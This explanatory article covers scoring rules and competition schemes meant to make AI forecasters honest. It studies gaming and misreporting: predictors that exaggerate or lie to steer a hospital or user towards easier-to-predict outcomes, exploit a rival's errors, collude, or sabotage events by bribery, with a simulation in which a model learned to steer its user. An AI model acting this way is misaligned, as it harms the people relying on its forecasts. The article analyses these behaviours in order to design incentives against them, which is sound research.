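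But real prices contain information. Suppose the challenger started with even odds and the model's private poll raises the chance to 60%. The price reflects other evidence, independent of the poll given who wins. If the price is 50 cents, the contract is worth 60. If it is 70 cents, the poll and the price together imply 78%. The contract is worth more than its price at any price, so the model earns the most by reporting 100% and always buying. A Brier reward on the outcome would still lead it to report 60%.

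### Showing the model the price

A model trained on a proper score can use the price as evidence. Its best forecast combines the price with whatever else it knows. That forecast is honest because it is the probability the model should act on. It will usually be more accurate too, as Gemini 3.8 Flash's forecasts were in the ForecastGym test.

The disadvantage is that such a forecast reveals less about the model's own evidence. In the last example, the model would report 78% when the price was 70 cents, but it would also report 78% if the price were 78 cents and the model had no evidence of its own. A trader who mistook the first forecast for independent evidence and combined it with the 70-cent price would count the price twice and arrive at 89%.

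The price can also reduce the incentive to look for evidence. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, training improved the model's Brier score by 0.025. The model could have improved it by 0.064 by copying the Polymarket price, without reading any news. A model that already copies the price has little left to gain from research. If the price is typically wrong by 5 percentage points, even perfect knowledge of the true probabilities would improve the Brier score by only 0.0025. For events with roughly even odds, clearly distinguishing an improvement of this size from luck would take about 1,600 outcomes. None of these training studies compared a model that saw the price with one that did not, so they don't show how much research a model would give up.

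Developers who want independent forecasts can withhold the market price, but a model that reads the news may find it anyway. In Levy's data, eight of the 1,024 news summaries contained the current Polymarket price or a figure close to it, and ten others contained outdated prices. Developers can also ask for one forecast before showing the price and another afterwards, and score both against the outcome. The first forecast shows what the model's own evidence implies, and the second is the one to act on.

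### Separating the forecast from the stake

A developer who wants both honest forecasts and trading profits can train the language model only on a proper score and use a fixed rule to turn its forecasts into trades. Trading profits then never affect the model's training, so training doesn't reward exaggerated forecasts.

Turtel and colleagues tested their trained model this way. In a simulation, they bought one contract whenever the model's forecast was above the Polymarket price and bet against the event whenever it was below, adding one cent to each trade for costs. The simulated profit over all the test questions was $52, compared with $39 for o1. Like Ana when she traded at a fixed price, the model made money despite being less accurate than the market.

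The rule for placing bets needs as much care as the forecaster. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena's rule, which spends $1 on every question, even when the model agrees with the market. It buys whichever side has the higher ratio of forecast to price. If a contract on an outsider costs 5 cents and the model puts its chance at 6% instead of the true 3%, the rule buys 20 contracts and loses an average of 40 cents. The same 3-point error on a contract correctly priced at 50 cents would lose nothing on average, before fees.

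The pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) separates the two less completely. It gives a model 1,000,000 units of play money and asks how much it would bet on another model answering a question correctly. The bet is hard to read as a probability. If bets paid even money, a model maximizing its average wealth would bet everything whenever it put the chance of success above 50%, while a Kelly bettor with a 60% forecast would bet only a fifth of its money.

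Even with a good stake rule, the forecaster has to learn from outcomes, which are scarce. Ye and colleagues asked for forecasts of each event on several dates before it was resolved. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks and improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626, with the largest gains on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. But forecasts of the same event all share one result, so the amount of independent evidence did not grow as much as the number of tasks.

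An outcome is also weak evidence of whether the reasoning behind a forecast was sound. Lee and colleagues note that a model can earn a good reward on a yes-or-no question without reasoning well, because only two answers are possible. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to write explanations that fit the result.

Feedback is also slow. A question about next year's election can't contribute to training until next year, so developers use past events and have to keep later news out of the evidence. Turtel and colleagues showed each question to their model only once because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. A proper score makes honesty optimal only while the outcome is uncertain. Once the model has learned that the challenger won an election, it scores best by giving the challenger a 100% chance, and it may start giving extreme answers to new questions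 too.

Long training can worsen overconfidence if the algorithm already encourages it. In the runs by Ye and colleagues that divided by the standard deviation, forecasts became steadily less accurate during training. Developers therefore need to check calibration on new questions throughout training. If they choose which version of the model to keep by trading profit, they bring back the incentive they removed from the reward.

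Even good calibration would not prove that a model reports what it believes, since forecasts can be calibrated but have no resolution. A separate stake rule at least makes the trades follow from the stated probabilities, so the system cannot say 60% and bet as though it believed 90%. The model could still withhold information from its forecast, but under a proper score this would lower its reward.

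## Can competition between predictors make them more truthful?

A proper score makes honest forecasting the best strategy only if the forecast can't change the outcome. But a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it. A predictor with this influence can improve its score by making the world easier to predict. Competition encouraged misreporting in single-prize contests, but here the right kind of competition can remove a reason to misreport.

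### How a lone predictor gains from its influence

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it matches the event's probability once people have heard it. Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 50% and 90% would both be self-fulfilling. Both are honest, but an honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Lower scores are better, so the AI benefits from announcing 90%, which makes a run more likely.

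The best forecast may not even be honest. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a forecast of p gives the run a chance of

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run becomes 94.6% and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.054. That is better than the 0.09 it would get by honestly forecasting 10%, which would probably save the bank.

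Weaker influence causes smaller distortions. If each extra point in the forecast raises the event's chance by α points, the forecast with the best expected Brier score satisfies

p − f(p) = α(p − ½),

unless it reaches 0 or 100%. The predictor therefore exaggerates away from 50%. With α = 0.2 and a self-fulfilling forecast of 70%, it does best by saying 77%, which makes the true chance 71%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best report is almost never self-fulfilling. For events with two possible results, they can design a proper score that keeps the error as small as they like, but it has to punish errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more results, no proper score can do this.

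Another approach is to train the predictor as if its forecasts had no influence. Suppose developers repeatedly retrain the bank-run model to match the probabilities that its last forecasts produced. If it starts at 50%, it drifts down to 10%, and if it starts at 70%, it drifts up to 90%. Either way, its final forecast matches the probability it produces, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes more generally that calibrated forecasts are always achievable when forecasts influence outcomes, but not always desirable.

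### Asking about each action separately

Forecasts mostly affect outcomes through what people do in response, so one can ask what would happen under each possible response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% lowers the chance of death to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A predictor gets its best Brier score by forecasting exactly 70%, so the patient goes without extra care.

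Forecasting a 20% chance of death with extra care and a 90% chance without it is correct whatever the hospital does, but a lone predictor still has a reason to lie. Deaths are easier to predict without extra care, where an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.16 with extra care (lower is better). If the predictor claims that extra care would raise the chance of death to 95%, the hospital will withhold that care, and nobody will discover that the claim was false.

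Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem for a single predictor if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't need to know that the hospital prefers patients to live.

### Paying each predictor the difference

Hudson's solution, which also appears in a 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses two predictors. Ana and Ben each forecast the chance of death with and without extra care, and neither sees the other's report. For each action, the hospital uses the more favourable of the two forecasts, then takes the action that looks best. After the patient lives or dies, it scores both forecasts for that action and pays each predictor their own score minus the other's.

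Let t be the true chance of death under the chosen action, a Ana's forecast and b Ben's. With Brier scores, Ana's expected payment is

[(b − t)² + t(1 − t)] − [(a − t)² + t(1 − t)] = (b − t)² − (a − t)².

The term t(1 − t) cancels because an easy outcome improves Ben's score as much as Ana's. This term gave the lone predictor a reason to steer the hospital towards the easier forecast.

Suppose Ana and Ben both know the true chances and make the same report. The table shows what Ana could gain by changing hers.

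| Both report (with care / without) | Hospital's choice | Ana's best change | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 90% | No extra care | Say 20% with care, so that the hospital provides it | 0.56 |
| 20% / 10% | No extra care | Say 90% without care, which leaves the choice unchanged | 0.64 |
| 20% / 90% | Extra care | None | 0 |

In the first row, Ana profits by revealing that extra care works, because the hospital then tries it and Ben's forecast proves inaccurate. The hospital has to believe the more favourable forecast so that one honest predictor can get a good action tried even when the other has dismissed it.

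Hudson proves that if the predictors know the true probabilities, in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would take with full information, and both predictors forecast honestly for that action. If there are exactly two predictors and the decision maker maximises expected utility, it can average their forecasts instead. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may not be able to outweigh the others.

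The predictors have no reason to lie about actions the hospital doesn't take, but little reason to be exact. Their errors stay limited because a rival can exploit large ones. Suppose a second treatment has a 25% chance of death and Ben says 60%. Ana could say 19%, which would make the hospital choose that treatment over extra care. She would be wrong by 6 points and Ben by 35. In equilibrium, forecasts for this treatment can therefore be wrong by only about 5 points, though forecasts for much worse actions can be further off.

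Hudson also proves that the only symmetric rules that can provide the guarantee are zero-sum rules of this form, with or without an added term that depends only on the other predictors' reports. A developer is therefore unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

Unlike in the last section, subtracting a rival's score would also affect group-based training, because different answers can lead to different actions, and the rival may score well under one action and badly under another.

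### Many actions and random choices

Real decisions have more than two options, and vague options bring back the original problem. If "extra care" could mean several treatments, a forecast might still influence which one the doctors use. So the hospital has to describe its options in detail, and it may end up with hundreds. Hudson shows that it can search them by splitting them in half, asking for forecasts conditional on choosing from each half, and repeating this with the half that has the better forecast. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options. The predictors can work out which option the hospital would eventually choose from each half, so they still have a reason to be honest.

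A hospital may also want reliable forecasts for treatments it rarely uses. In 2011 Yiling Chen and co-authors showed that a lone predictor will be honest about every action if the decision maker gives each action some probability of being chosen and divides the chosen action's score by its probability. The score for a treatment with a 1% chance of being chosen is therefore multiplied by 100. But the hospital would sometimes have to choose treatments it knows are terrible, and training would take a great deal of data if some choices were very rare.

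With two predictors, the hospital can randomise among acceptable treatments only. It could randomly assign 95% of patients to the treatment with a 20% chance of death and the rest to the one with a 25% chance. It would get honest forecasts for both and never withhold care. Hudson proves that a decision maker whose randomising meets certain conditions chooses each action with the same probability as if it had known the truth.

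### Testing the idea in a toy environment

Hudson tested the relative score in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user was more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility. Training adjusted the model according to both the accuracy of its forecasts and their effect on the user's choices. Ordinary training on past events doesn't include that effect, so the experiment shows what happens once a model can learn to steer the user, but not how likely that is. Hudson suggests that a model might also learn to steer by searching for high-scoring forecasts, or because developers keep the models that score best in use.

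Without competition, the model became more accurate than the others on the actions the user chose, because it steered the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's utility stopped improving. With the relative score, accuracy rose on both the chosen actions and all actions, and the user's utility kept rising. The differences were statistically significant.

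Hudson implemented the competition in two ways. In the first, the model competed against an exact copy of itself. The two always tied, so steering the outcome brought no reward, and the training signal was nearly the same as if the forecasts had no influence. A developer who can remove that influence from training directly would therefore gain little from this version. In the second, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model, which then competed against each other.

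When Hudson tried to retrain models that had already learned to steer, the second version eliminated steering faster and more completely than training without the influence did. Its advantage over the exact copy was not statistically significant. In the 2025 paper, Hudson suggests that small disagreements helped because the more accurate predictor gained when the user chose the action the two predictors disagreed about, which exposed the other's error. The same incentive can be harmful when one predictor has much more information than the other.

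### When one predictor knows more

Suppose treatment A has a 20% chance of death and treatment B has a 40% chance. Ana knows both figures. Ben is right about A but thinks B has a 70% chance. If Ana is honest, the hospital chooses A and she expects to earn nothing. If she claims B has a 19% chance of death, the hospital chooses B. She is wrong by 21 points and Ben by 30, so her expected payment is 0.09 − 0.044 = 0.046. The patient's chance of death doubles from 20% to 40%. Ben has no reason to object, since he thinks Ana is wrong by 51 points.

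To profit in this way, Ana has to know where Ben is wrong. Once the hospital has chosen a treatment, a model of Ben doesn't change Ana's best forecast for it, just as with ordinary relative scores, but she can use the model to decide which treatment to push for. If Ben habitually exaggerates the risks of new treatments, Ana can gain by getting the hospital to choose them. The mechanism rewards this rival exploitation whenever Ben's errors are large enough.

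In this example, Ana can gain by lying only if Ben's error about B exceeds the 20-point gap between the treatments, because she must forecast less than 20% for B. Small differences in knowledge would therefore mislead the hospital only when the treatments were about equally good. Averaging the two forecasts removes this protection. Ana could then forecast B honestly and claim that A has a 95% chance of death. The averages would be 57.5% for A and 55% for B, so the hospital would choose B. Ana would expect to earn 0.09, and nobody would test her forecast for A. She would still gain from the same lie if Ben were wrong about B by only 5 points.

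### Copies and collusion

Two copies of one model can serve as predictors with the same information, but each copy must treat the other's report as fixed. If a copy predicts that the other's report will always match its own, its expected score is zero for every possible report, so the score gives it no incentive to report honestly.

Copies also share mistakes, and competition can't correct an error that both predictors make. Two predictors that put every patient's risk at 50% each earn zero, just as two perfect predictors would. Either could gain by learning more, but improving its Brier score by 0.01 would earn it 0.01, the same as a lone predictor. The relative score removes a reason to steer the decision, but it doesn't increase the reward for understanding medicine.

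Two predictors who care only about their scores cannot gain by colluding, because their payments always add up to zero. The learning agents that colluded in simulated markets could take money from other traders, but two predictors have nobody else to take it from. With three predictors, two could profit at the expense of the third.

Collusion is more worrying if the predictors also care about what happens. Suppose both want the hospital to save money by withholding extra care. If both say that extra care would raise the chance of death to 95%, each earns zero, the same as if both were honest. The only incentive against lying is the 0.56 that either could gain by breaking the agreement, which may not be enough if they care strongly about the money saved.

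### Making the world harder for a rival

Ana can't gain by making the world generally less predictable, since this hurts Ben's score as much as hers. But she can gain from a surprise that only she expects.

Suppose Ana and Ben both give the front-runner in the mayoral race a 90% chance. If Ana secretly bribes the front-runner to withdraw and then reports 0%, her Brier score is 0 and Ben's is 0.81. Her relative score rises from an expected zero to 0.81. With an ordinary Brier score, the bribe would have improved her expected result by only 0.09, so competition makes her gain from the sabotage nine times as large. The method is therefore better suited to systems that can only make forecasts than to agents that can also send messages, spend money or trade.

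### Solving the problem without a rival

A rival is not the only way to cancel t(1 − t). Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, estimate it from repeated cases. If n similar patients receive the same treatment, a share m of them die and the forecast was p, the penalty is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

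On average this equals (p − t)², so the predictor gains nothing by choosing easier cases. The method works with a single predictor and as few as two patients per treatment. But a predictor that lies about extra care and is honest about withholding it also has an expected penalty of zero. The predictor has no reason to tell this lie, but if it does, there is no rival who would benefit from exposing it.

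Boeken and colleagues also consider paying the predictor mainly for the decision maker's results, plus an accuracy bonus too small to affect which action it favours. The hospital could also split the job between two predictors. One would recommend a treatment and be paid according to whether patients survive, and the other would forecast the result and be paid under a proper score. This would avoid the problem with treatments A and B, because Ana could not gain from Ben's errors.

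These methods require the decision maker to put a value on each outcome. That is simple enough when the outcome is survival, but harder for a government choosing an economic policy. If the payment depends on how satisfied the government says it is, the predictor has a reason to influence the government's answer. Hudson's method doesn't require values for individual outcomes, but the decision maker has to compare whole sets of forecasts, which is difficult when there are many possible outcomes.

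### Deciding which outcomes to forecast

*Decision-Relevant Predictions*, a follow-up by Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), uses competition to shorten the list of outcomes. In its example, a company must decide whether to update its software. The company values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. With separate probabilities for all four outcomes, keeping the old software is worth 7.6 on average and updating 7.45. If the forecast combines the two kinds of failure and the company assumes they are equally likely, the values become 7.1 and 7.8, so the company wrongly chooses to update.

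Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can reliably make a single predictor give the shortest list of outcomes that includes everything relevant, because the company can't tell what the predictor has left out. In their solution, one predictor proposes a list and earns more for a shorter one. A second predictor can then divide the outcomes further, and if this changes the company's decision, it wins a large payment from the first. The first predictor therefore has a reason to separate minor failures from major ones, but not to list technical details that wouldn't affect the decision.

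Hudson and colleagues applied the method to language models that propose tests for computer code, and reported that a small set of tests allowed a weaker judge to evaluate the code accurately. Their theory still assumes that both predictors have the same beliefs. The second predictor can reveal a risk that the first left out, but not one that neither knows about.
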